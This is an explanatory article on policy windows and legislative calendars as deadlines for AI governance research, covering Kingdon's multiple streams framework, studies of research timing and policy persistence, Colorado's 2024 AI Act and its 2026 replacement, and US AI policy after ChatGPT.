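# Policy windows and legislative calendars as deadlines for AI governance research

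## What is a policy window, and how does it set a deadline for research?

A policy window is a limited period in which a government could realistically adopt a proposal. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (2013; first published in 1984), which examines why United States federal officials attend to some subjects at a given moment and not to others. His answer, known as the multiple streams framework, is that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, and that such moments are rare and short.

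This matters to researchers who hope to influence laws, including those who study AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that control how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures set their calendars independently of research timetables, which depend on funding, data and peer review. A team may need a year to find out which accidents AI developers are able to detect, while the drafters of a bill settle the definition of "accident" in one week of committee meetings. The European Union's AI Act and California's bill SB 1047 both went through legislative calendars like this. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists, among the consequences of badly managed agendas, windows that close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them. That remark concerns governments in general, and the theory behind it is much older than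 the debate about AI.

### The three streams

According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon built the framework on interviews with more than 240 participants in federal policy-making, mainly in transport and health. He took the underlying idea from the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen used in 1972 to describe decisions in universities and other complex organisations. In that model, problems, solutions and people move through the organisation separately. People don't start from a problem and then search for its solution, and a decision depends a good deal on which problems, solutions and people happen to be present when somebody has to choose. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) describes Kingdon's version as one in which advocates usually have a solution first and then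 look for a problem that suits it.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials regard as problems. Many bad conditions last for decades without officials feeling obliged to act. Officials learn about conditions from indicators such as the unemployment rate, from feedback on existing programmes, and from focusing events, which are sudden events that draw attention to a problem, such as a disaster or a striking product launch. Even after a disaster, somebody has to persuade officials that the condition is a problem of a particular kind. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård calls people who do this "problem brokers". Herweg and colleagues include academics among them, along with journalists, civil servants, parties and interest groups.

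In the policy stream, the specialists on a subject work out solutions. These officials, legislative staff, academics, and analysts in think tanks and interest groups form what Kingdon called a policy community. They propose, criticise and recombine ideas, often while nobody outside is paying attention. Kingdon called the slow part of this work "softening up". An idea's advocates publish it, raise it at hearings and conferences, and put it into bills they expect to fail, until other specialists stop finding it strange. According to Herweg and colleagues, the proposals that come through tend to be technically feasible and affordable, to fit the community's values, and to be ones that a majority of politicians could plausibly support.

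The politics stream covers who holds office, how many seats each party has, what organised interests want, and what politicians think the public mood is. An election can change most of this overnight without changing the problem or the proposals.

Two assumptions about policymakers explain why timing matters so much. The first is that they have very little time for any one issue. The second is that they work under ambiguity, which Herweg and colleagues distinguish from uncertainty. More information reduces uncertainty but not ambiguity, because ambiguity means that people can think about the same circumstances in several ways. Their example is COVID-19, which a government could treat as a matter of public health, civil rights, the economy or globalisation. Better infection figures would not have settled which of these it was. So a researcher who arrives on time with excellent data may still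 lose to someone who has offered a more persuasive account of what the problem is.

### How a window opens and why it closes

Policy entrepreneurs join the three streams, which Kingdon calls coupling. They are people inside or outside government who invest time, money or reputation to get a proposal adopted, and they usually have the proposal well before they have an opportunity to advance it. When a problem becomes prominent, they present the proposal as the answer to it. When a new government takes office, they present the same proposal as part of what the government promised. Because they do not control these opportunities, Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, compare them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Herweg and colleagues add that at least one political entrepreneur, someone in an elected leadership position such as the relevant minister, must also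 back the idea and try to gather a majority for it.

Windows open in the problem stream or the politics stream, not in the policy stream, and this is perhaps the part of the theory that researchers most need to know. A study that only offers a better solution, however good, has to wait for an opening that comes from elsewhere. There is a partial exception when a study supplies the indicator or feedback that first alarms officials, because the researchers then act as problem brokers.

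The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, summarizes Kingdon's reasons why windows close. Officials may think they have fixed the problem or decide that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis may pass, a key person may leave, or no single alternative may emerge. Researchers can help supply a worked-out alternative, but they can do almost nothing about a resignation or a fading crisis. Because officials only need to believe they have fixed the problem, a weak law can close a window as firmly as a strong one.

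Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude from Kingdon's account that specialists may need to produce solutions before policymakers take any interest, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch. They add that many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

### What Kingdon found about researchers

Kingdon distinguished the agenda, which is the list of subjects to which officials are paying serious attention, from the alternatives, which are the proposals they seriously consider once a subject is on that list. He found in his interviews that academics, researchers and consultants shaped the alternatives more than they shaped the agenda. A visible cluster of participants, including the president, prominent members of Congress, the parties and the media, did most to set the agenda. A hidden cluster, which included researchers,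 career officials and congressional staff, did more to generate the options from which politicians chose.

The evidence is limited to one national government in the late 1970s, two main policy areas, and what participants told an interviewer. Academics can also act as problem brokers, which gives them some influence over the agenda. Still, if Kingdon was roughly right, his finding explains why research has deadlines. People who supply alternatives, unlike those who set the agenda, cannot choose when an issue comes up. Other people choose the moment, or often nobody does, so the alternatives have to be ready when it comes.

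### Windows with a date and windows without

Kingdon compared the policy window to the launch window of a space mission. Steffen Brunner, quoted in Hudson's *Policy Windows*, explains that a mission that misses its window must wait until the alignment is right again. Engineers can calculate the next alignment years ahead, but people can predict the next policy window only some of the time.

Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, gathered Kingdon's remarks on policy windows. Some windows open on schedule, when a law comes up for renewal or an election or budget round is due. Others open when an airliner crashes or an election produces an unexpected result. Kingdon thought that regular cycles governed a large share of windows and warned against concluding that the process was essentially random. He wrote of both kinds that "if a chance is missed, another must be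 awaited."

Howlett turned these remarks into a classification with two dimensions: whether the window opens in politics or with a problem, and how much institutional routines govern its opening. Routine political windows follow from fixed procedures, such as budgeting. Discretionary political windows depend on what an individual politician decides to do. In a spillover problem window, people bring a related issue into a window that is already open, as campaigners for rail safety might after an air crash. A random problem window opens with a crisis. Howlett derived the testable claim that the more institutionalised a type of window is, the more often it should occur.

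He tested the idea on the Canadian federal parliament between 1977 and 1992 by counting how often members mentioned six subjects: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, capital punishment and drug use. He then applied spectral analysis, which breaks a series of counts into regular waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. If attention came at random, no wave would stand out, but at least one did in all six series. Mentions of acid rain had cycles of six and twelve months, the constitution six, Native affairs and nuclear power four and six, drug use six and eight, and capital punishment five and thirty.

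This is decent evidence against pure randomness. It is weaker evidence about windows than it looks, because a parliament that stops sitting every summer will discuss almost anything in cycles, and because Howlett counted discussion, not the adoption of proposals. A year later, in the same journal, Stuart Soroka objected to the data, the statistics and the reading of the theories, and Howlett (1999) replied in the same issue. The safe conclusion seems to be that a fair part of the Canadian parliament's attention recurred at regular intervals in those years.

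A research team that knows a law will expire in four years can plan back from the renewal and choose questions it can answer in time. Nobody knows when an accident will open a window, so the only way to prepare for that kind of window is to have finished research ready.

### What critics say, and how later authors replied

The most common complaint about the framework is that few studies test it as Howlett's did. By 1998 scholars had applied it to privatisation in Britain, France and Germany, to American drug policy and to reform in Eastern Europe, but Howlett remarked with some surprise that none of them had tested it empirically. In 2016 Cairney and Jones examined the framework's impact on empirical research and complained that many applications borrow its vocabulary without testing anything. This is partly because the vocabulary is so easy to pick up. IPPA's *Multiple Streams Framework*,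 the outline of a conference panel on the book's fortieth anniversary, describes the framework as one of the most accessible and most widely applied theories of the policy process. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis wrote a guide in 2024 partly because scholars measure the key concepts inconsistently, so two studies may both report an open window and mean different things by it.

This problem affects the idea of the window most. A scholar who studies a law that passed will find a recognised problem, an available proposal and willing politicians, since a law could hardly have passed without them, and will conclude that a window was open. Where no law passed, the scholar often can't tell whether no window opened or one opened and nobody used it. If most windows do close unused, most of them leave little trace, and a study of successful laws will miss them. A historian can work with a label that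 people can apply only afterwards, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide in March whether to hurry a paper.

Later authors replied by stating in advance what evidence would count against their claims. Herweg and colleagues specify that a government is very likely to act once people see a problem as a threat to its re-election, and an observer can look for signs of that before any law passes. They also wrote hypotheses for countries without contested elections. One is that problem brokers are more likely to press an issue when the ruler has delegated it to someone else, because the ruler can then deflect the blame. This hypothesis is useful because a study could find the opposite. Cairney (2024), in *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, doubts that such work will change general practice. He expects the added rigour to appeal to a small core of specialists but not to the many scholars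 who use Kingdon's own work and little of what followed it.

Other critics, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), object in *Who Is a Stream* that talk of streams flowing and interacting reveals little about the mechanisms at work or who is acting. They propose assigning a distinct group of people to each stream. Epistemic communities, which are networks of experts, define the problem. Instrument constituencies promote a particular policy tool, such as emissions trading, largely regardless of the problem. Advocacy coalitions compete to have their preferred option adopted. This scheme places many scientists in the problem stream, which is hard to reconcile with Kingdon's finding that researchers mainly shape the alternatives. Kingdon's finding has better support for now, because he based it on interviews, while Mukherjee and Howlett offer a conceptual scheme for others to test. Researchers probably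 both define problems and shape alternatives, in proportions that vary with the subject.

The streams may not be independent, since one specialist may define a problem, draft the solution and advise the minister. Herweg and colleagues accept that the streams may overlap in practice, but they keep independence as an analytical assumption. Scholars can then treat the streams as separate and look for the point at which somebody brought them together.

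### From a window to a set of dates

The objection about hindsight is much weaker once a bill exists, because a legislature announces its dates. Kingdon's original account stopped at the agenda. Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer extended it in 2015 by dividing the window in two. The agenda window is the period in which an issue can get onto the agenda. If an entrepreneur succeeds, a decision window opens, in which legislators can still settle the content of a specific bill. During this second window, a political entrepreneur tries to put together a majority through package deals, concessions and some manipulation. General proposals are useful in the agenda window, but by the decision window the participants are arguing about clauses, and a researcher who wants their attention needs something to say about a clause.

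The legislative cycle is a legislature's fixed calendar, from a bill's introduction to its signature, its veto or the end of the session. An invented bill with made-up dates illustrates how this calendar works, though real legislatures differ in the number and order of their steps.

Suppose a state legislature with two chambers sits from January to the end of August. On 12 September, between sessions, an AI system that allocates ambulances breaks down and several patients die. Newspapers cover the story for weeks. A state senator decides to introduce a bill requiring developers of such systems to report any serious accident to a state office within 72 hours. From then on the calendar looks like this.

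| Date | Step | What a new finding can still change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Last day for members to send drafting requests to the legislature's lawyers | Whether the bill relies on reporting, or on inspections or licences |
| 10 February | Last day to introduce a bill | Which developers must report, and what counts as an accident |
| 8 April | Committee hearing in the first chamber | Definitions, exemptions, the 72-hour limit |
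| 5 June | Vote in the first chamber | How members vote |
| 3 July | Committee hearing in the second chamber | Exemptions and figures that are still in dispute |
| 21 August | Last day for amendments | Single words and figures |
| 31 August | Final vote and end of the session | How members vote |
| 30 September | Last day for the governor to sign or veto | Signature or veto |

Suppose researchers want to know how quickly developers notice accidents. They need seven months to collect and analyse the records, and two more to write up the result for legislators and explain it to the committee's staff. If they begin on the day of the ambulance failure, they finish on 12 June. The first chamber voted a week earlier, but the second chamber's committee meets in three weeks and can still use the finding. Suppose they find that half of all accidents come to light only after five days. Developers could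 not meet a 72-hour limit that runs from the accident in those cases, so the committee amends the bill to start the limit when the developer discovers the accident.

That correction is useful but small. In January the same finding could have raised the larger question of whether the law should require developers to monitor their systems so that they notice accidents sooner. But to have the result by 15 January, the group would have had to start in the middle of the previous April, five months before the failure that got the legislature's attention. In practice, producing solutions ahead of attention means spending nine months on a subject that may never get a policy window.

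A second group reaches the same result in June but waits four months for a journal to accept the paper. The governor signs the bill on 24 September, and the paper comes out on 12 October. The paper is late research, meaning research published after lawmakers fixed the text of the decision it addresses. The cutoff in this example is 21 August, the last day for amendments. A study published on 10 September would also be late, even though it might still have helped persuade the governor to veto the bill.

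Whether a paper is late therefore depends on the decision it is meant to inform. The October paper is too late for the text of the statute, but it is early for the form on which developers report if the state office hasn't yet designed it. It may also be early for the legislature's next look at the subject. If the senator had agreed in August, in exchange for two votes, that the law would expire after five years, the renewal would be a predictable window in Kingdon's sense, and the second group would have more than four years to prepare for it.

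## What do studies show about research that misses its moment?

The October paper in the invented example came too late for the statute but in time for the reporting form, and perhaps for the renewal. How often real research gets such a second chance depends on how much officials care about when a finding reaches them and how often legislatures return to a subject. AI law is too new to provide much evidence on either point, so the best evidence comes from health policy, a century of American referendums, and town votes on buying farmland and open space.

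### How often people blame the timing

The broadest evidence on timing comes from *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014). A systematic review gathers all the research on a question under search rules set in advance. Oliver, Innvar and colleagues searched medical and social-science databases for work from July 2000 to September 2012. They screened 6,879 records, read 430 texts in full and kept 145 studies, most of them about health. They then counted how many studies reported each barrier to the use of evidence and each facilitator, or factor that helps.

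Oliver and colleagues found that poor timing or lack of opportunity was the third most common barrier to officials' use of research, appearing in 42 studies. Poor access to research came first, with 63, followed by unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings, with 54. Officials' weak research skills appeared in 26 studies and costs in 25. The review updated one from 2002, which covered 24 health studies and also listed lateness among the main barriers.

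Good timing was less prominent among the factors that helped, appearing in 24 studies, compared with 49 for collaboration between researchers and policymakers and 39 for good relationships with policymakers. These factors probably overlap. A researcher who talks to a committee's staff every month will learn that a hearing has moved to April, and may finish the paper in time because of it. The staff could then correctly credit either the relationship or the timing for their use of the paper.

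The figure of 42 covers both research that came out too late and officials who had no time or opportunity to use research. A paper that appears two months before a vote is on time, but it won't help an official who is too busy to read it. The number of studies that specifically reported late research is therefore probably smaller.

A more serious limitation is that most of these studies recorded what people thought had happened. Of the 145, 109 reported perceptions and 64 reported experiences, while only 14 had documentary proof of how policymakers used evidence and 11 observed it directly. Studies that questioned both researchers and officials often included more researchers, and a researcher whose work nobody used has a motive to blame timing. Oliver and colleagues counted mentions without weighting them, so a minor irritation counts as much as a factor that decided the outcome. They also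 found that the answers hardly differed between rich and poor countries, or between health and criminal justice, and suggested that the studies' similar methods might explain this.

The review by Oliver and colleagues gives good reason to believe that lateness is a common obstacle, but it doesn't estimate how many decisions an earlier paper would have changed. They found few studies that explored when or why a given barrier matters. To find out how often timing is decisive, researchers would have to compare findings of similar quality, some that reached lawmakers before they settled on a text and some that arrived after, and trace what became of each.

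### Research that changes minds slowly

Counting barriers makes most sense if using research means that an official reads a study and then decides something. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how governments use social science, argued from the late 1970s that this seldom happens. In what she called the problem-solving model, an official facing a decision lacks a fact and gets it from a study, so a late study is useless. She thought that research more often works through "enlightenment", which she also called "knowledge creep". Ideas from many studies reach officials through colleagues, conferences, consultants and newspapers, and over the years they change what officials regard as a problem and which remedies they think of first.

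In "Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion", Carol Weiss argued that many policies take shape through small steps by many people, such as a memo, a budget line or a reply to a complaint, and that nobody involved could point to the moment of decision. When she interviewed officials in mental health agencies, many said that research had influenced their work, but few could name a study and the decision it had settled. She thought they had absorbed the research so well that they had forgotten where their ideas came from. If policy is often made this way, much of it has no single deadline for researchers to miss.

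With the ambulance law, suppose that over the five years before the renewal, a dozen papers report that developers notice accidents late. By the renewal, the committee's staff may take it for granted that developers must monitor their systems, and argue only about how. The October paper would have contributed to that change even if no legislator ever opened it. This resembles what Kingdon called softening up, except that softening up needs advocates for a particular proposal, while knowledge can creep without them.

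Weiss's account is hard to test. If officials cannot name the study that influenced them, an observer can't easily tell influence from coincidence, and a disappointed researcher can always claim that a neglected paper is still having a gradual effect. Oliver and colleagues could hardly have detected such gradual influence, since only 12 of their 145 studies followed events over time. Weiss herself warned that nobody checks the findings that gradually shape officials' thinking, so oversimplified and outdated ones spread as easily as sound ones. This danger is probably greater in AI than in mental health. A finding about what a particular model can do may be false two years later, while a finding about institutions, such as how quickly companies report accidents, is likely to last longer and so is better suited to influencing policy slowly.

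### When policymakers act before the research exists

In Kingdon's theory and Weiss's account, ideas are already circulating when officials need them. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) argue in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that governments sometimes act when specialists have no worked-out proposal, and that the multiple streams framework does not account for such cases.

Hemesath and Wenzelburger start from the framework's idea of ambiguity, which they call interpretative ambiguity because it concerns rival readings of the same facts. They think it describes most policy-making well, but they add a second condition, epistemic ambiguity, in which people know so little that they can't say which data to collect or whether there is a problem at all. Their example is a coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first the ambiguity is epistemic, because nobody knows what caused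 the rise, whether it will last or which neighbourhoods it threatens. It has become interpretative by the time the first measurements point to one neighbourhood, some residents distrust the way officials collected them, and the city argues about whether to build walls or restrict housing.

In the early stage, softening up doesn't work as it usually does, because specialists can't judge whether a proposal is feasible or what it would cost. If a disaster or another focusing event then draws public attention, policymakers feel pressure to act anyway. According to Hemesath and Wenzelburger, they turn to "ad-hoc solutions", temporary measures that rest on a rule of thumb. The most likely rule is the precautionary principle, under which a government restricts something until evidence shows that it is safe. Policymakers may also borrow a measure from another field or country, guard against the worst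 case, or adopt something largely symbolic. Hemesath and Wenzelburger cite the European moratorium on genetically modified organisms and the regulation of nanotechnology as cases of precaution without firm evidence.

When data are scarce, experts' reputations and appeals to values and emotions carry more weight, so a respected scientist may shape a law without having a finding to offer. More data do not end the argument, because groups use the new findings to support positions they already hold, and far-reaching proposals lose ground to small adjustments. Hemesath and Wenzelburger describe a period between these stages when some preliminary data exist and people have not yet lined up behind rival interpretations. Agreement is possible then, though fragile. If they are right, a rough finding in that period could have more influence than a precise one three years later.

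Hemesath and Wenzelburger say that their argument still needs empirical testing. It also makes the theory harder to prove wrong. Kingdon's version implies that an opportunity will usually pass unused if nobody has a proposal ready, and a case study could contradict that. Once ad-hoc solutions count as well, the framework can accommodate both laws that rest on years of preparation and laws that rest on none. Researchers can address this by establishing how uncertain a subject is before looking at what the government did. Hemesath and Wenzelburger suggest some signs of uncertainty, including disagreement between experts, a lack of data and the newness of the phenomenon.

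Much of AI policy would count as highly uncertain by those signs, so lawmakers may not wait for research. Researchers who finish late may find a law already in place that was based on a rule of thumb. This matters more because evidence on how long policies last suggests that many of these ad-hoc laws would not be temporary.

### How long a narrow result lasts

Economist Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford University studied whether a vote on a policy still makes a difference decades later. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces the abstract of his paper. He could not simply compare policies that passed with policies that failed, because those that passed were already more popular and would have had better prospects anyway.

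He used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. If one of two similar ballot measures wins 50.4 percent of the vote and the other wins 49.6 percent, voters liked them about equally, and bad weather or a different contest on the same ballot could have reversed either result. If the winner is in force forty years later and the loser is not, the most likely explanation is that one passed and the other failed. A single pair is weak evidence, since other events could have affected either measure in the meantime. With hundreds of measures, a researcher can plot vote share against the chance that the policy is in force years later and look for a jump at the threshold. The size of the jump is the estimated effect of passing.

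Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that voters had decided since 1900 in close referendums, defined as those within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Passing a referendum raised by more than 40 percentage points the chance that the policy was in place 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers.

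The record of proposals that lost narrowly helps show whether a missed window comes back. Many passed in the following years or decades, but few did after that, and about three in five were not in force a century after the vote.

Freitas-Groff attributes the pattern to salience, meaning how much attention voters and politicians pay to a subject. Referendums take place when interest is unusually high. Interest then falls, so few people try to repeal what passed or revive what failed. He found no evidence that living under a policy changed voters' minds about it. He concludes that many policies are in place or absent for reasons unrelated to what voters want today.

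He also considered another possible explanation, that nobody bothers to repeal trivial measures. But the pattern was much the same for policies with large and small effects, and across topics. It was weaker for policies that had drawn more public interest before the vote, and for those that seemed likely to draw more afterward. That supports his own explanation, but it also means that his headline figure will be too high for subjects that stay contested.

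These results suggest that researchers can lose a lot by being late. Without its expiry date, the hypothetical ambulance law might not have come up again for decades, and the October paper would have had to wait as long. Low attention could conceivably help small technical corrections pass, since nobody would bother to oppose them, but Freitas-Groff recorded whether policies survived, not whether their definitions were amended.

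He studied a slightly different question from the one researchers usually face. He compared proposals that passed with proposals that failed, whereas most research affects what a proposal contains. He also counted a policy as in place if some version of it was, so a law could survive in his data even if legislators had rewritten every clause a researcher cared about. All his proposals had reached a ballot, so his data leave out windows that closed before anybody drafted a proposal.

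Most AI rules come from legislatures, so it matters whether the pattern holds outside referendums. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of legislation and of referendums abroad. In the US Congress, though, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, and he saw something like this with taxes too. He suggests that a first defeat matters less where politicians can bargain over how strong a measure should be. In an AI bill, they could bargain over fines, exemptions and reporting deadlines.

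### Towns that lost and voted again

The losing measures in Freitas-Groff's study spanned a century and all kinds of subjects. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) looks more closely at the first five years after a vote, on a single subject. It uses a database of 1,640 referendums in which 1,031 American towns and cities asked voters for money to preserve open land between 1988 and 2012. Like Freitas-Groff's study, it compares places on either side of the threshold for passing.

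Within five years, places that had narrowly lost held on average 0.47 more referendums on land preservation than places that had narrowly won, and passed 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues infer from this that nearly half of the losing places tried again and more than a quarter succeeded. These shares are approximate because, as they concede, the method measures only a difference, and part of the gap may come from winners who felt no need to ask again. The new attempts came quickly, with the gap in referendums held already about 0.3 after one year, well over half the five-year gap.

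After a narrow defeat, the margin improved by about 11 percentage points at the next vote. This might be because an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, or because voters warm to a question they have seen before, but Gill and colleagues could not tell which. Support was also stronger in votes held on the day of a presidential election, when turnout is high. The researchers found little sign that towns redesigned their proposals in any consistent way after a narrow defeat. Most kept the same method of financing, for instance.

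Even with later attempts, land funding in the places that lost the first vote never caught up, on average, with funding in the places that won it. Freitas-Groff estimated that a successful campaign had an effect of about 60 percentage points if nobody tried again after a defeat, compared with a little over 40 when losers could return. Later attempts would then recover perhaps a third of the loss from a narrow defeat. His estimate depends on the fairly strong assumption that passing a measure has the same effect on the first try as on any later one.

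A town can revive a failed land measure more easily than a legislature can revive a failed AI bill. Voters approve roughly three in four of these measures, the question is a simple yes or no, and the town can ask it again at the next election. Gill and colleagues could not tell from the database whether the second vote concerned the same piece of land. Legislators don't face the same limits on what they can propose, but they have less time for any one subject. They still try again, and Gill and colleagues note that bills rarely pass in the year they are introduced and that sponsors often bring them back until a window opens.

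These second attempts all had backers, because a land referendum gets onto the ballot only when a resident, an official or a group pushes for it. Gill and colleagues therefore treat the proponents as policy entrepreneurs. After a narrow defeat, researchers can probably best judge whether the window will return by checking whether those people are still at work. If they are, a paper that comes out a month after the vote may be early for the next one. If they have given up, which nobody will announce, it could be years early.

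### Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 and replaced in 2026

Colorado looks like a counterexample to the claim that policies persist once they pass. In May 2024 it enacted SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI in high-stakes decisions. The Act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or sex. It placed duties on developers and the businesses that use their systems. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act*, AI companies and even the governor, Jared Polis, complained very soon after enactment that the law went too far.

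Colorado's 2024 AI Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In 2025 lawmakers tried to amend it, failed to agree, and postponed it to 30 June 2026. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes what followed. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Act in federal court on constitutional grounds, and on 24 April the US Justice Department filed a complaint in support. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general to pause enforcement during the dispute, without settling whether the Act was constitutional. Lawmakers introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 Act never took effect.

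National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) explains that the replacement is narrower in most respects. It removed many of the burdens on businesses, but also two of their protections.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated decision-making technology that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Fields covered | Education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, government services | Largely the same fields |
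| Main duties | Impact assessments, risk management policies, disclosures to the attorney general, notice to consumers | Notice to consumers, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome, correction of data, human review |
| Exemption for small businesses | Yes | No |
| Safe harbour for firms that follow recognised risk frameworks | Yes | No |
| Date of effect | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

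One law cannot overturn an estimate based on more than 800 policies. About a fifth of the policies that narrowly passed in Freitas-Groff's study were also no longer in place a century later, and Colorado's legislators, unlike the voters he studied, could rewrite their own law at the next session. Yet the reversal was strikingly fast, and his explanation for why policies last accounts for it better than his headline figure does. He argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention to them. In Colorado, the companies and the governor never stopped. The long gap between the law's enactment and its effective date gave opponents a deadline to work towards, and in December 2025 the White House directed the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. While AI remains this contentious, AI laws will probably last less well than the average state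 policy. Attention may move on, and laws that survive until then could be much harder to change.

The findings of Gill and colleagues also apply here, but with the sides reversed, because the law's critics were the ones who had lost. They tried to change the law in 2025, got only a delay, and came back a year later with more support. State senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 Act, also sponsored its replacement. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes him on the earlier law: "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time."

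Hemesath and Wenzelburger would expect a bold early measure to give way to a more modest one, as happened in Colorado, but this is weak support for their theory. They attribute the change to accumulating knowledge, which lets people contest a measure on better grounds. Colorado's Act had never been in force, so it had produced no experience to learn from. The objections of companies and the governor, and then the lawsuit, explain the change more simply.

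Colorado's 2024 policy could reasonably count as surviving by Freitas-Groff's standard, under which it is enough for a version of a policy to remain. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) concludes that the state has not abandoned AI regulation. It still regulates automated decisions about jobs, homes and loans, and still requires businesses to tell people about them. A researcher who had helped choose the fields the Act covered would see most of that work in force in 2027, but one who had spent 2024 working out how a deployer should carry out an impact assessment would find that the duty had disappeared. For people who work on the content of laws, whether a particular clause survives matters more than whether the policy does, and none of the studies of persistence measured the survival of clauses.

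The legislative calendar was also misleading in the second window. SB 26-189 went from introduction to signature in 13 days, which left almost no time to publish a finding or explain it to a legislator. But Mondaq reports that the bill reflected the recommendations of a work group on AI policy that Polis had convened the previous autumn, and much of the content took shape in that group's discussions. A paper published in July 2024, two months too late for the original Act, had more than a year to reach the group's members before they first met. A paper published in April 2026, when the lawsuit had made the Act national news, was probably too late for the second window as well.

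## What research was ready when attention surged after ChatGPT in 2023?

Researchers had more than a year to reach the members of Colorado's work group. They had much less time when interest in AI surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main federal decision of that period, eleven months later. A team can rarely design, fund, carry out and publish a study that fast, so the order's drafters had to rely on ideas that somebody had already written down or could write down quickly.

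### Federal thinking about AI before ChatGPT

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used Kingdon's framework to find out what was on the federal agenda before the surge. He studied 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in all, that the government had listed as its key strategic documents on AI. He marked each mention of a problem, solution, focusing event or indicator, paragraph by paragraph, and weighted the documents equally so that the longest would not dominate. He wanted to know whether officials saw AI in the traditional way, as a matter of growth, rivalry with other countries and expert advice, or were moving towards social goals and public participation.

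Innovation appeared in 59 documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. But innovation was the theme mentioned most often in 40 documents, and ethics in only 12. The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment (making AI systems pursue what people actually want) together made up about 16 percent of the problems mentioned.

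The scandals and accidents that critics of AI often cite rarely appeared in the documents. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, and nearly 96 percent of the events Schiff counted were of the traditional kind, such as technical advances or a computer's victory in a game. Warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, came up so rarely that Schiff dropped it from his list of problems. It had fewer than 63 mentions, compared with 4,689 for the sixteen problems he kept.

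The solutions were closer to what came later. Four familiar ones (cooperation between government and industry, research funding, access to data, and a larger skilled workforce) made up 53 percent of all mentions. Risk assessments, standards, monitoring and reporting came next. In Kingdon's terms, specialists had softened up officials for testing and reporting years before ChatGPT, but for other reasons, such as getting consumers to trust AI enough to use it.

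Schiff coded the documents alone. Almost all of them come from the executive branch, so they show little of what members of Congress or lobbyists thought, and they stop almost two years before ChatGPT. He argued that people worried about AI's social effects could still find a willing audience if they turned their concerns into workable proposals, though he thought deeper reforms might need a crisis. The journal accepted his paper on 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT came out.

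### How much attention rose

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* counted mentions of AI in legislatures around the world and AI-related bills in the US Congress. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked Americans whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide | 1,247 in 2022 | 2,175 in 2023 |
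| AI-related bills introduced in Congress | 88 in 2022 | 181 in 2023 |
| US adults more concerned than excited | 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August 2023 |

The first two measures roughly doubled from a level already well above zero, so ChatGPT sped up a trend that had begun earlier. The totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. In *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) analysed 150 AI-related bills from the whole of the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), fewer than the AI Index found in the first of those two years. Growth within a single count is therefore more informative than any of the totals. It still doesn't measure decisions, since a member of Congress can introduce a bill with no prospect of passing it.

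Pew's first survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when most Americans had not yet used it. Concern rose by 14 points over the next eight months, after barely changing in the previous year.

### From January to October 2023

The first useful document to appear after ChatGPT's release was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, published it on 26 January 2023. It was ready because Congress had asked for it in a law enacted two years earlier. The October 2023 executive order on AI cited the framework as a step to build on, along with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House had published in October 2022.

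OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter drew a great deal of attention, but it did not specify how governments would check that laboratories had stopped, and no government adopted the proposal.

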